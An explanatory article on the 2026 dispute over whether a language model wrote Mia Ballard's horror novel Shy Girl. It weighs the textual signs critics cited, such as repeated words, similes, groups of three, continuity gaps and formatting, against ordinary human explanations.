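# The textual signs cited as evidence that AI wrote the novel Shy Girl

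## The novel and the accusation against it

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel by Mia Ballard, an American poet and fiction writer. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, and the publisher Hachette then acquired it and released a British edition that November. In March 2026 Hachette discontinued that edition and canceled the American one, after readers and the New York Times argued that a language model wrote much of the text. (Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.) Ballard denies using one, and nobody has established who or what wrote the text.

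### Story and editions

Gia is thirty, has obsessive-compulsive disorder, has lost her accounting job and is about to lose her apartment. She meets Nathan on a sugar-dating site, where people look for wealthier partners to support them. He offers to pay off her debts if she lives as his dog for eight hours a day. He does not let her go home, and during seven years of captivity she begins to grow fur and claws. When he decides to release her, she kills him.

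Gia narrates all of this in the first person and the present tense, so a reader who finds the sentences overwrought could attribute them to a narrator who is ill, frightened and possibly turning into an animal. In the essay *Dog Eat Dog*, the novelist Chandler Klang Smith (2026), who bought both the self-published and the British editions, gives a reason to doubt that defense, because Gia's language hardly changes as she does. Early in her life as a dog she is still laughing "quietly, bitterly, at the absurdity of it", which Smith points out is not the sort of thing a dog would think. Smith presents this as a weakness in the characterization, not as a sign of AI.

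The text exists in more than one version. The self-published edition is a 237-page paperback. The Washington Times (2026) dates it to February 2025, while Goodreads gives March 1. Reviewers could also get free advance copies through NetGalley. Wildfire, an imprint of the Hachette-owned British publisher Headline, published the UK edition on November 6, 2025. On its sales page, *Shy Girl*, Hachette UK promised a bonus chapter and an extra short story called "Harold".

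The American edition was to come from Orbit, a division of Hachette Book Group, Hachette UK's sister company. According to Orbit's *Acquisition Announcement*, Orbit bought the North American rights from Wildfire and planned to add new chapters and a short story. It put the book on the list of Run For It, a horror imprint that Orbit (2024) had announced in July of that year.

So a sentence a critic quotes from one edition may not appear in another. Ballard's explanation of any AI wording concerns the editing of the self-published edition. Neither Orbit nor Hachette UK advertised rewriting of the chapters readers had already seen, but that is weak evidence that they were unchanged.

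Sources disagree about when the US edition was due. Orbit announced it for April 2026. An early version of Hachette Book Group's *Shy Girl* page gave April 7, and by March 17 another Hachette listing gave April 21. Days later, Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reported the cancellation and gave the date as May 19. The Washington Times also wrote May, but the trade magazine Publishers Weekly still gave April. Most likely, Hachette first planned the book for April, postponed it more than once, and had it scheduled for May 19 when it canceled.

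### Reception and sales

Many early readers liked the book, and some especially liked the prose. One Goodreads reviewer wrote in April 2025 of being "obsessed with the way Mia Ballard writes", and another novelist's cover endorsement praised the book's "lyrical prose". Other early readers found it overwritten and repetitive.

Accounts of the affair usually cite about 4,900 Goodreads ratings for *Shy Girl*, averaging about 3.5 out of five stars. Those figures are correct for late March 2026, when the accusation had already spread widely online. Copies of the book's Goodreads page from three dates give a better idea of what happened (the averages are calculated from the star counts).

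| Date in 2026 | Ratings | Average | One-star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | 4,120 | 3.77 | 184 |
| March 24 | 4,888 | 3.51 | 474 |
| September 1 | 5,268 | 3.34 | 751 |

Between January and March the total rose by 768, and one- and two-star ratings account for 492 of that rise. Some of the change came from people who changed their minds. On the March Goodreads page, a reviewer who "did really enjoy" Ballard's books attributes a new one-star rating to the alleged use of AI and to a separate complaint that the cover of the self-published edition used a painting without the artist's permission. Other reviewers report that the artist has since been compensated. By September, Goodreads had four times as many one-star ratings as in January, while the number of five-star ratings had barely changed.

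The January average of 3.77 is therefore the better measure of how readers rated the book when most of them had not heard that AI might have written it. The measure is imperfect because a few reviewers had said they suspected this as early as July 2025.

The UK edition sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Washington Times, which cites the sales tracker NielsenIQ BookData. That figure excludes ebooks and any copies Ballard sold on her own before Wildfire took over the book.

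### Accusation, denial and outcome

Suspicion grew online through January 2026, and in March the New York Times investigated. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the Times's analysis found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and an over-reliance on groups of three. An AI detector, software that uses statistical patterns to classify text as human-written or AI-generated, had put the AI-generated share of the text at 78 percent. The Times took its evidence to Hachette, which dropped the book in both countries a day later. Ballard denies using AI and blames an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published edition.

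### What counts as a tell

People in this dispute call the features on the Times's list "tells". A tell is a feature of a text that a reader takes as a sign that a language model wrote it.

The signs cited range from a single phrase to a quality of the whole text. One Goodreads reviewer, an editor who was "quite certain" that ChatGPT wrote the novel, pointed to the phrase "His amusement curled like smoke", which the reviewer said also appeared in other ChatGPT-written books. Smith points to what the essay calls compressibility, meaning that the prose circles each event without adding much to it, so a reader could condense it and lose little. In one scene, Gia sees a dog cage and asks Nathan whether he has a dog. Smith finds that the lines between her question and his answer add nothing new and only "put space on the page".

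Either observation could be correct and still prove little, because human novelists also write similes about smoke, and many of them pad their prose. A sign's strength as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs in AI-generated text than in comparable human text, which here means commercial horror, much of it self-published and lightly edited. The editor who recognized the smoke simile knew the AI side of that comparison from experience, but the review gives no indication of how often the phrase, or something close to it, appears in horror novels written without AI.

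Even if a tell is a strong one, it bears on only one of the things that people have said about *Shy Girl*.

### Three claims that the coverage merges

Critics have claimed that the book's prose is bad, that a language model wrote it, and that Ballard knew a model had written it. Each claim could be true without the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the prose is bad is a matter of taste, and readers were criticizing it long before most of them thought about AI. A reviewer in May 2025 complained of typos and repetitive phrasing without suggesting that a machine was responsible. Publishers Weekly's *Shy Girl* (2026), a trade review from January 27, called the novel "lackluster" and short on depth, and did not mention AI either. Readers who suspect AI can still like the book. Smith believes that a language model wrote most of the prose but admires the plot, especially the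 jump halfway through to a section headed "Year One", where the story goes from covering a few days to covering years.

The two claims are easy to confuse after the fact. One Goodreads reviewer panned the novel in March 2025, mostly for its plot: Gia takes absurd risks, rarely resists, and gets her revenge in the last few pages. A year later, after the cancellation, the same reviewer added a note saying that the use of AI explained why the book had been "so fucking bad". That may be true, but the reviewer's original complaints were mostly about the plot and were made without suspecting AI, so they are not independent evidence that AI wrote the prose.

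It is hard to establish from the finished text whether a language model worded it. Rachel Noorda, a researcher who studies the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that accusations of AI use are "incredibly difficult to prove" and will inevitably catch some authors who did not use it. Smith admits to having no proof and to being unsure what would count as proof. Smith also doubts that a reader who had not already heard the accusation would have noticed, with any confidence, a split between a human plot and a machine's prose.

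Ballard accepts that someone used AI on the book but denies that she did so or knew about it. The dispute is therefore about how the manuscript was produced and what she knew, which close reading cannot establish. A paragraph generated by a language model has the same wording whether the author pasted it in or an editor did so without her knowledge, and even a detector that never made a mistake could not distinguish the two cases.

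Press coverage often skipped over these differences. The headline of Somers (2026) in the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, presents the second claim as settled, although the article puts the Times's "evidence" in quotation marks. In *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, the novelist Lincoln Michel (2026) wrote that Hachette had canceled the book "because the author used LLMs" (large language models). This asserts the second and third claims and gives them as Hachette's reason, though his subtitle more carefully calls the novel "(Seemingly) LLM-Authored". The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reported that Hachette had investigated and concluded that large portions were AI-generated. The Hachette spokesperson's statement quoted by Newser contains no such finding, only a commitment to "protecting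 original creative expression and storytelling".

Other writers were more cautious. Publishers Weekly attributed the withdrawal to "strong suspicions of AI use", and the literary scholar Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, wrote of accusations and of what the Times "claimed was evidence".

### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

The second claim also needs splitting, because a language model can contribute more or less to a text. AI-generated text is text that a language model worded, no matter who supplied the idea or plot. AI-assisted text is text that a person and a language model worded together, or that a person wrote and a model then rewrote. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a woman notices a dog cage in a stranger's house, and pastes the reply into her manuscript. The scene is AI-generated, even though the cage was her idea. If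 she writes the scene herself, asks the chatbot to make it more frightening and keeps some of the new sentences, the scene is AI-assisted.

A long book can contain both AI-generated and AI-assisted text, and the distinction is less clear when a rewrite keeps hardly any of the original wording. Still, it fits the two main accounts of *Shy Girl* fairly well. Smith guesses that Ballard devised the story and a model wrote most of the sentences, which would make the book largely AI-generated, but allows that Ballard may have used AI for everything or not at all. Ballard says she wrote the novel and her editor ran it through AI, which would make it AI-assisted. The extent of that assistance is unclear. According to the Washington Times, Ballard says she cannot describe how the editing was done because she plans to take legal action.

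## Repeated words, similes and groups of three

Most of the evidence critics have offered against *Shy Girl* comes from individual sentences. Later coverage drew mainly on three lists of signs: one from an anonymous Reddit poster who claimed to be a book editor, one from the YouTube book-review channel frankie's shelf, and one from the New York Times. All of the lists include groups of three, and the first two also include overused words.

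According to Wall, the Reddit poster complained that almost every noun in the novel had an adjective in front of it, that similes kept being attached to the characters' actions, that descriptions came in lists of three, and that certain words appeared too often. The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* adds that the poster listed smells and em dashes as habits of chatbot prose. Wall dates the post to the middle of 2025, but Futurism's *Plot Twist* dates it to January 2026. The later date is more likely, since journalist Amy Cavender's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* also describes a long January thread about whether ChatGPT wrote the book.

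The editor on Goodreads who recognized the smoke simile made two of the same complaints that month, in nearly the same terms. "Every noun is preceded by a flaccid adjective," the editor wrote, and every action is followed by "a repetitive, boring simile." One of these critics may have read the other, or they may be the same person, so these may not be two independent observations.

The frankie's shelf video is more than two and a half hours long. It goes through the novel line by line, according to *Shy Girl is a window to the future* in SHuSH, a publisher's newsletter. Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside* (2026) reports that the host objected to the word "sharp", to recurring silence and humming, and to sentences of the form "No ___, no ___: just ___". The Post's *‘Shy Girl’ controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* adds another example,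 a door latch whose position the novel describes in threes.

Chandler Klang Smith, in *Dog Eat Dog*, admires this cataloguing but disagrees with some of the host's conclusions. Smith read the novel because of the AI accusation and looked forward to the uncanny feeling the host had described, but never felt it and hardly noticed the verbal patterns. A list can make a habit look more conspicuous than it is in the novel, where other sentences separate the examples.

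### Adjectives

The Reddit poster and the Times both object to the adjectives, but for different reasons. The poster objects that there are too many. When nearly every noun has an adjective, the reader cannot tell which details matter, and many of the adjectives repeat what the noun already conveys. In the first scene, for example, Nathan comes in trailing "the sour stink of liquor", where "sour" adds little to "stink".

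The Times, quoted in The Week, complains of "excessive use of melodramatic adjectives", meaning adjectives that tell readers how strongly to feel. In the same scene, Gia calls her scratchy tulle dress "a cruel lover". A few lines later, the man who is actually cruel to her "enters like a storm", but the narration has already used "cruel" for the dress.

According to The Week, the Times made its list with the help of several AI detectors. The quoted finding includes no counts and no threshold for "excessive", so another reader could not check it by repeating the Times's procedure. The poster's claim is easier to test, because anyone can count how many of the nouns on a page have an adjective in front of them.

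### Similes

A simile compares one thing to another, usually with "like" or "as". Novelists use them constantly. The Reddit poster objected specifically to similes that come immediately after a character's action.

One simile that Goodreads reviewers quoted from the novel is "The rage leaves slowly, like the last embers of a fire." The word "slowly" already describes how the rage leaves, so the embers add little except a familiar picture. In another, Nathan's words are "circling like vultures, their wings heavy with meaning". The comparison is clear by "vultures", but the sentence goes on to give the words wings and load the wings with meaning.

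Readers also found the comparisons generic. Miller's Book Review's *Bookish Diversions* quotes the Times's description of complaints about "generic and confusing metaphors and repetitive phrasing". The images of smoke, embers, vultures and storms are generic in that they could appear in almost any thriller. Gia is a former accountant who crochets, and none of these images draws on anything she would know better than another narrator would.

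The reviewers who quoted the embers and the vultures, however, admired them. Their reviews, from February and June 2025, are both enthusiastic. Another admirer wrote that "I could tell Mia was a poet". For these readers, the feature that others attributed to a machine was the main evidence that a poet had written the book.

In a comment on the frankie's shelf video, which The Daily Dot reproduces, Ballard wrote that the acquaintance who edited the book changed a lot of the wording and "encouraged me to lean more poetic", and that she listened. If that is accurate, Ballard may have written some of the extra similes herself, on that advice, and readers could not tell which ones from the style alone.

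### Groups of three

The rule of three is the habit of arranging words, phrases or details in threes. It is much older than language models, and speechwriters and advertisers rely on it because three items feel complete. *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026) quotes an ordinary example from the novel, which introduces its heroine as "thirty, alone, and unraveling". The phrase is fine because it briefly tells the reader three different things about her.

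Groups of three become irritating when the third item is there for rhythm. The Post gives the example of a latch, though it does not quote the sentence. A latch has few possible positions, so a third description adds very little.

The author's note in *Shy Girl* may be better evidence than the story itself of where the threes come from. In the note, Ballard explains the book as a response to what society expects of women, and several Goodreads reviewers quote the same passage from it. Within 41 words, the note has "caretakers, peacekeepers, and forgivers", then "to endure, to adapt, to rise above", then "feral and bloody and unapologetic", a far higher density of threes than in the novel's opening.

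If Ballard wrote the note without a language model, then she favors groups of three herself, and finding them in the novel is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. If a model wrote or reworked the note as well, the groups of three are consistent with the accusation. The note's origin is as uncertain as the novel's, so there is no way to tell from the note which explanation is right. Anything Ballard published before chatbots became widely available would be a better guide to her habits.

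### "Sharp", silence and humming

The most famous sign cited is how often the novel uses the adjective "sharp". A Reddit user quoted by The Daily Dot counted 186 uses, and Dorn puts the figure at over 180. Jezebel's figure of "hundreds" is an exaggeration.

Dorn quotes eight examples:

- Gia's tears feel like "something sharp and terrifying".
- Her rivals on the dating site are "sharper and shinier" than she is.
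- Nathan's laughter is "sharp and jagged".
- His voice, a paragraph later, is "soft but sharp".
- A hot shower is "sharp and grounding".
- Her shame is "sharp as a knife edge".
- Her guilt is "sharp and intrusive".
- Her new claws have tips "sharp enough to leave faint scratches" in leather.

Of the eight things described as "sharp", only the claws could cut anyone. English speakers often talk about sharp voices and sharp pangs of guilt, and an editor who saw each of the eight in isolation would probably query only the shower. Readers were bothered by how often the word came back and how many unrelated things it described, including laughter, guilt and hot water, which it no longer helped to distinguish.

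In six of the eight examples, "and" or "but" joins "sharp" or "sharper" to a second adjective, and the novel's second sentence has another such pair, "brittle and sharp". Dorn presumably picked lively examples, so the true proportion may be lower. But if the pattern holds across the book, the text repeats a way of pairing adjectives as well as a word. Counting these pairs would be more interesting than counting the word alone, because the pairing is a more specific habit than a favorite adjective.

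Jezebel writes that the word can apparently "never be avoided on any given page". This cannot be literally true, because the word appears 186 times and Goodreads lists the paperback at 247 pages. At least 61 pages must lack the word, and more if some pages have it twice, as the scene with Nathan's laughter and voice suggests.

The video's complaint about silence includes whole phrases. According to Jezebel, "the silence wraps like a noose", "silence is loud" and "silence stretches" each appear more than once. Frequent mentions of silence prove little in a novel about a woman locked alone in a room, but her situation is a weaker explanation for the repeated wording. The repeated phrases are therefore better evidence than the references to humming, since Jezebel gives no example of those from the novel, and lights and refrigerators hum in plenty of human fiction.

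In March 2025, ten months before the frankie's shelf video, a Goodreads reviewer wrote that the novel used the same similes and phrases on nearly every page, and singled out the word "raw" and the phrase "time stretched thin". The review did not mention AI, so at least some of the repetition was noticeable to a reader who was not looking for it. After seeing the video, the reviewer revised the review and said that the host had covered every complaint from the first reading. Another reviewer, who gave the novel five stars in January 2026, had heard that others found the writing repetitive or suspected AI, and disagreed on both points.

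### Denials and dashes

The template "No ___, no ___: just ___" rules out two things and then offers a third, so it is also a group of three. A critic who counts it as both counts the same words twice.

Dorn quotes a similar construction from *Shy Girl*, in which Gia's tears "are not despair, not hopelessness", but "feel like something else entirely". The sentence denies despair although nobody in the scene has suggested it, then denies hopelessness, which is nearly the same thing. It never says what the "something else" is. This is probably the clearest example in the published coverage of what critics mean when they say that the prose sounds impressive but tells them little.

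Cavender describes a shorter version, "this isn't x—it's y", and connects it with the em dash, which many readers now associate with chatbots. The novel has at least one sentence of almost exactly this kind. As Gia drives away from the house, she looks at her hands and finds that "they're not hands anymore—claws". The denial is necessary here because her hands really have turned into claws, and the sentence describes her seeing claws where she expected hands.

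Cavender also points to a dash in the opening paragraph, after the remark that bruises should not appear if Gia wears her socks. The dash introduces an exception, "but they always do", which is one of the most common uses of a dash in English and does not follow the "isn't x" formula. Miller's Book Review, written by an editor, vows to keep using em dashes. It names dashes, "x/y constructions" and the rule of three as standard tells in a single sentence, and admits that the editor "came dangerously close to committing all three offenses" while doing so.

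### Counting the first two paragraphs

SHuSH prints the novel's first two paragraphs in full, so readers can check some of these complaints against continuous text. Gia is already a captive. She wears a pink dress, tight pigtails and white socks, and Nathan comes in drunk with a cake. The passage has eight sentences and 203 words, counting "there—but" as two words.

The critic who wrote the newsletter chose the passage to make a point, and follows it with disbelief that a major publisher could have read it and wanted the book, so it calls for some caution as a sample of the novel's prose. The critic did not search the whole novel for its worst page, since the opening is an obvious thing to quote. But a plain opening would have been less likely to be quoted, and many novelists write more elaborately at the start of a book than later on.

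Similes with "like" are easy to count. The passage has four:

- the tulle brushes Gia's fur "like a thousand tiny teeth"
- Nathan "enters like a storm"
- the frosting is "like plastic dipped in sugar"
- the frosting is also "like something that belongs on a screen"

That is one simile for every 51 words, which is a lot. Two of the four follow an action, as the Reddit poster said, and two describe the cake. The plastic frosting is arguably the best image in the passage, because it is specific and fits the scene's false sweetness.

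The passage gives less support to the complaint that almost every noun has a melodramatic adjective. It has 46 nouns, not counting pronouns such as "something", and nine of them, about one in five, have an adjective directly in front: pink dress, tiny teeth, cruel lover, quiet violence, white socks, second heartbeat, sour stink, pastel air and pink frosting. Most of these adjectives are not melodramatic, and four are colors if "pastel" counts as one.

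About fifteen more adjectives come after the word they describe, as when the tulle is "brittle and sharp" or the ache is "low and rhythmic". The two sets together make up roughly one word in eight. The passage does have many adjectives, but the poster's description of where they appear is wrong for this part of the book.

Groups of three are rarer in the passage than the accusations suggest. There is one clear case, in which Gia is a thing shaped "for looking, for praise, for command". The sentence about Nathan's entrance could count as a second, because it uses the verbs "dragging", "filling" and "turning" in a row, although the first describes Nathan and the other two describe his presence. Pairs are more common. The passage has "brittle and sharp", "low and rhythmic" and "steady and insistent", and Gia's head becomes "something neat" and then "something pleasing".

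Several words recur close together. "Brittle" describes the dress in the first paragraph and the air in the second. "Pink" appears twice, and "something" and "too" appear three times each. Repeating "pink" makes sense because the dress and the cake are part of the same sickly decor, and "too" connects the hair, which is "too tight", with the frosting, which is "too smooth" and "too perfect". Repeating "brittle" is harder to defend, because fabric and air have little in common that the word could describe.

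By far the most frequent device is a noun phrase added after a comma at the end of a statement, renaming or interpreting what came before. Neither Wall's summary of the Reddit post nor the Times's list mentions it. The bows pull at Gia's hair, "a quiet violence made beautiful". The socks have frills, "a whisper of innocence over the bruises beneath". The ache is "a second heartbeat in my ribs". There are eight of these phrases, and each of the first six sentences has at least one.

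The eight phrases take up 70 of the passage's 203 words, about a third. Most of them explain an image that the reader has already understood. For example, hair pulled so tight that it stretches the skin is plainly a kind of violence, and the sentence then adds the word "violence". This may be partly why Smith described the prose as compressible. But cutting all eight phrases would remove the most important information in the opening. The phrase about the bruises, "the ones he says shouldn't happen if the socks are there", shows that Nathan makes up rules, that Gia has learned to repeat them, and that following them does not protect her.

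### From a count to a rate

Raw counts are hard to compare because longer texts tend to contain more similes and repeated words. A rate per 10,000 words adjusts for length. It is the number of uses divided by the number of words in the text, multiplied by 10,000. For example, four similes in 203 words is 4 ÷ 203 × 10,000, or about 197 per 10,000 words.

| Feature of the opening | Count in 203 words | Rate per 10,000 words |
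|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase added after a comma | 8 | 394 |
| Simile with "like" | 4 | 197 |
| "Something" | 3 | 148 |
| "Brittle" | 2 | 99 |
| Clear group of three | 1 | 49 |
| "Sharp" | 1 | 49 |

These rates describe only the opening, which is so short that one extra use of a word changes its rate a lot. The novel has 247 pages according to Goodreads, and Publishers Weekly gives 256 for the American edition. At a typical 250 to 300 words per page, that is roughly 62,000 to 77,000 words. "Brittle" almost certainly does not keep up its opening rate, because in a book of 65,000 words it would then appear about 640 times, more than three times as often as the notorious "sharp".

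The count of "sharp" covers the whole book, so it gives a more reliable rate. The 186 uses amount to between 24 and 30 per 10,000 words, depending on the book's length, or about 29 if it has 65,000 words. Even at that rate, if the uses were spread at random, somewhat more than half of passages as long as the opening would not contain the word. This helps explain how an attentive reader such as Smith could read the novel without being struck by the repetition.

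"Hundreds" of uses, even if it were accurate, would be weak evidence, first because the count ignores the length of the book. A fantasy novel of 200,000 words with the same 186 uses of "sharp" would have a rate of about nine per 10,000 words, a third of the rate in *Shy Girl*.

The second reason is that a rate needs something to be compared with, and neither Dorn nor Jezebel nor The Daily Dot gives a figure for any other novel. An average for human writers would help, but the spread matters too, because writers vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone counted "sharp" in a hundred horror novels by people and found an average of five per 10,000 words. *Shy Girl*'s rate of 29 would be nearly six times that average, but if five of the hundred novels also reached 29, one human-written novel in twenty would match it. The same count would be needed for AI-generated horror. If 40 out of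 a hundred AI-generated novels reached 29, the high rate would be eight times as common among them as among the human ones, which would be useful evidence, though well short of proof. If only five did, the rate would not help to distinguish AI writing from human writing.

Another problem with the count is that readers chose "sharp" after noticing how often it appeared in this book. Nearly every author overuses a few words, so a reader who looks for an overused word in a novel will usually find one, perhaps "dark" or "suddenly". A fair test would fix the list of words, and decide whether "sharper" and "sharply" count, before anyone opened the book.

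It would also need novels that no chatbot could have helped to write. Dorn traces the subgenre of *Shy Girl*, violent horror about women's anger, to Rachel Yoder's *Nightbitch* and Eliza Clark's *Boy Parts*. Both came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are safe examples of human prose on similar subjects. But they had professional editors from the start, and an editor would probably have cut some of the excess uses of "sharp". Self-published horror from the same years would be a closer match.

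## Errors of sense, continuity and formatting

Critics also point to images that make no sense, facts that change between scenes, and broken page layout in *Shy Girl*. Careless people make nearly all of the same mistakes, though these look like stronger evidence of AI than a favorite adjective because a novelist may repeat "sharp" by choice but wouldn't want a plot hole. In her comment on the frankie's shelf video, which The Daily Dot reproduces, Ballard admits that she published the book without a careful final read.

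### Metaphors that do not parse

In the Today, Explained podcast episode *Is it a bad book or is it AI?* (2026), the journalist Imogen West-Knight counts similes that "don't quite make sense" among the familiar signs of AI writing. A good test is a passage included in the episode, in which Gia calls herself "a shape carved by someone else's hands", then "a thing devoured piece by piece until there is nothing left but obedience". The passage then names two more things that are left, "the quiet and the hurt", and by the end only the hurt remains. Gia is being made in the first image and eaten in the second. A generous reader can reconcile the two, since Nathan creates his pet by destroying the rest of her, but the reader has to supply that connection.

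Other passages also become inconsistent when a second image is added. Nathan's words circle "like vultures". In the next sentence, as quoted by a Goodreads reviewer, they "loop endlessly, setting deeper each time" and carve out a hollow, but vultures circle overhead and do not sink into anything. When Gia's rage dies down like embers, it leaves "something hollow, a calm so thin it feels like the edge of a blade", but a blade's edge has no inside to be hollow.

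Some of the odd images make sense. Nathan's voice is "soft but sharp, a knife wrapped in velvet", a familiar way to describe a threat in a gentle tone, even though it sounds contradictory. Dorn, who quotes it, also quotes Gia's tears "carving space for whatever comes next". This is the third passage that mentions carving, and each was picked out by a different source for a different reason. In two of them, the carving leaves an empty space that Gia cannot fill or describe.

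A language model can produce this sort of muddle because it chooses each piece of text to suit what came just before. "Carving" suits "deeper", even if neither suits vultures. A person revising one sentence at a time can make the same mistake. A writer who adds images to a finished draft, as Ballard may have done on her editor's advice, can easily combine two that clash.

*granta, ketchup randomness, and the problem with AI metaphors*, a blog post about a different text, uses "ketchup randomness" to describe AI metaphors that are random, applied like a condiment, and nonsensical as a whole. The examples from *Shy Girl* only partly fit. They are decorative, but words that go round in someone's head and sink in are easy to understand, and the vultures are only a distraction. Human writers have long mixed metaphors in this way too.

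### Gaps in the story

The New York Times listed "gaps in logic" among its findings. The Week quotes the phrase without an example, but readers have given many.

The simplest error concerns Gia's cage. The novel describes it as latching shut and only later mentions that it also locks, so a Goodreads reviewer spent "ages" wondering why Gia did not just climb out. A model that writes one scene at a time can give the cage a different fastening in each, especially if the earlier scene is not in the text it is working from. The same error can occur if a novelist decides halfway through that the cage needs a lock and forgets to go back and add it. Copy editors look for such errors, but Ballard says she could not afford a professional editor.

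The treatment of Gia's obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a larger inconsistency. Early in the book, according to another Goodreads reviewer, she lines up her shoes, assigns meals to particular days and chews her food a set number of times. In *Dog Eat Dog*, Chandler Klang Smith writes that the illness stops mattering once Gia becomes Nathan's dog, about 95 pages in. She develops no new rituals and, as far as Smith can recall, never thinks about it. A five-star Goodreads review from June 2025 praises a scene in which Gia realizes how unhygienic it is to live like a dog, so the illness may not disappear completely, but one scene is not much for seven years of captivity.

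If someone asked a chatbot for a captivity scene and mentioned the collar but not the OCD, the reply would probably leave the OCD out. An equally good explanation is that a human novelist needed the OCD mainly to get her heroine into the house, and might have lost interest in it after that. *I wanted to like this book so bad*, a reader's review on the book app Reado, points out that Nathan's offer appeals to Gia because her illness makes her want clear rules.

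Smith also noticed that Gia is inconsistently cautious. She assures her friend Kennedy that she has "even made a list of potential risks and how to mitigate them", and Kennedy believes her. Yet Gia goes to a stranger's house without telling anyone the address. She must be lying about the list, but neither woman suggests this. A model could produce the line because a sensible person would say it in that conversation. Smith's own explanation, offered as an uncharitable one, is that Ballard confuses the perfectionism of OCD with caution, which would explain the contradiction without AI.

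The "Year One" heading is weaker evidence. It comes about ten pages before Gia realizes that Nathan will not let her go after the agreed eight hours, and Smith says one might call its placement a mistake. But a heading does not have to reflect what the narrator knows, and her first day in the cage is part of year one. At least one reader found the heading effective, writing on Goodreads that it "hit hard" and signaled that something terrible was coming. If the placement is a mistake, the most likely cause is an outline divided into years, which a person or a model could have filled in without moving the headings.

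Smith calls the novel indecisive about whether Gia really turns into a dog. Nathan seems to notice the change, since he shaves her, but later she can stand upright, talk and drive. *Review of Shy Girl by Mia Ballard* asks how a dog drives a car, and why Nathan kept the car in working order for so many years.

*Shy Girl by Mia Ballard*, another blog review, by a reader who had an advance copy of the American edition, mentions a possible answer. Severe malnutrition can cause lanugo, a growth of fine body hair, and Gia takes hers as a sign that she is becoming an animal. If she is a starving woman who believes she is a dog, the shaving and the driving both make sense. The half-canine stillborn baby she holds up to Nathan's camera is harder to explain, although the only account of it is hers. The car is still a plot convenience. A model could easily have given Gia hands or claws as each scene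 required, but a novelist could have deliberately left it unclear whether her body changes.

### Padding and compressibility

Smith's own proposed sign of AI writing is compressibility. A Goodreads reviewer gives another example besides the dog-cage scene, about half a page on Gia's reaction to a knock at the door, which the reviewer summarizes as "it was jarring". That summary would have lost something if the passage had revealed whom she expected or what she was hiding.

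Smith would expect more characterization in that space. The dialogue states feelings outright, and the characters' movements reveal little about them, even in scenes of violence. Smith also wanted Gia's language to break down as she does, the way the narrator's spelling and grammar follow the rise and fall of his intelligence in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*. A model asked to continue a story would tend to keep the same voice. But a changing voice is hard to sustain for a whole novel, and many human writers never attempt it.

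Readers can share Smith's complaint about padding without suspecting AI. Dead End Follies' *Book Review : Mia Ballard*, which does not mention AI, says the 200-page novel would work better at either 100 or 400 pages. The reviewer found too much inner monologue for a lean horror story and too little real transformation for a psychological one, so some of the problem is missing material. The reviewer liked that the chapters get shorter with each year, as if Gia were disappearing. That would be a deliberate formal effect of the kind Smith looked for in the sentences, unless the author was hurrying toward the end.

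Smith guesses that a model wrote most of the prose while Ballard devised the plot and characters, because the prose repeats itself within scenes but the scenes keep the story moving. Turtle, a homeless man on whom Gia has a crush, is also much more vivid than any other character. Smith suspects that the model had a handful of concrete details about him that it lacked for the others. On this theory, the model would pad its prose when it had no good details to work with.

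Turtle is equally consistent with a human having written the novel, because human novelists write better about the characters they care about.

Smith considers whether a model could have supplied the plot too. The novelist Naomi Alderman, who has tried plotting with AI, thinks models are poor at outlining but might manage a formulaic thriller. Smith doubts this applies to *Shy Girl*, because the transformation has no clear cause in the rest of the story and because the action spans seven years, while thrillers usually take place over a short time.

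Smith thinks that Ballard created both the plot and the characters, and that the characters are mostly bad. If so, continuity errors such as Gia's forgotten illness and imaginary list may well be Ballard's own mistakes rather than signs of AI writing. Smith is tentative about the whole theory and claims no proof.

### Formatting

According to The Post, the frankie's shelf video also criticizes the book's "baffling formatting". A Goodreads reviewer with a physical copy gives the fullest description, reporting pages where the text stops halfway down and continues on the next page, and paragraphs that break mid-sentence. The reviewer first wondered whether the layout was meant to show Gia losing her mind, before suspecting AI. The Reado reviewer also first thought the errors were intentional, perhaps a sign that Gia's boundaries were cracking.

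Bad layout is very weak evidence that AI wrote the text. Text pasted from a chatbot can bring stray line breaks with it, but the Goodreads reviewer had already suggested a simpler cause, that someone had written the book in a word processor and inserted the page breaks by hand. Breaks that fall at the bottom of a large page end up in the middle of a smaller one. A reader of an online copy noticed no formatting problems, which suggests that the fault lay in the print layout. Ballard says that she did not format the book herself and could not afford a professional to do it.

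### Too many typos, or too few

Readers disagree about how many typos the novel has. Jezebel reports that the host of frankie's shelf found strange conceptual errors and nonsensical prose but almost no ordinary mistakes in spelling or grammar, a combination the article calls distinctly "non-human". But several Goodreads reviewers complained of typos, and one cited them as part of the evidence for AI. The obvious explanation is that they read different editions.

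| Copy | Date of comment | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Physical copy, self-published | May 2025 | Typos, stray page and line breaks |
| Copy used by frankie's shelf, apparently self-published | January 2026 | Odd formatting, almost no spelling mistakes |
| Advance copy of the reissue | February 2026 | Spelling and grammar errors |
| Online copy | March 2026 | No formatting problems noticed |

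The difference between the editions does not explain the conflicting reports of spelling mistakes. In her reply to the video, Ballard says that the formatting and editing problems it discusses are absent from the traditionally published edition, which implies that the host had the self-published one. So the critic who found almost no spelling mistakes was probably reading the version in which others found many. The reviewer with the advance copy, which included the extra story from the reissue, called the book "full of spelling errors". Advance copies often go out before the final proofreading, so Ballard could still be right about the finished edition.

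Smith compared the self-published and UK editions, though not page by page, and found little change to the text. Lincoln Michel guesses in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* that Hachette UK only copyedited the book and checked it for typos. The two accounts are consistent, since a copy editor can correct spelling and layout without rewriting sentences. However, the reviewer with the advance copy counted 109 uses of "sharp", fewer than the 186 that readers usually cite, which suggests heavier editing. Either someone cut 77 of them, which Smith would probably have noticed, or the larger count includes words such as "sharper" and "sharply".

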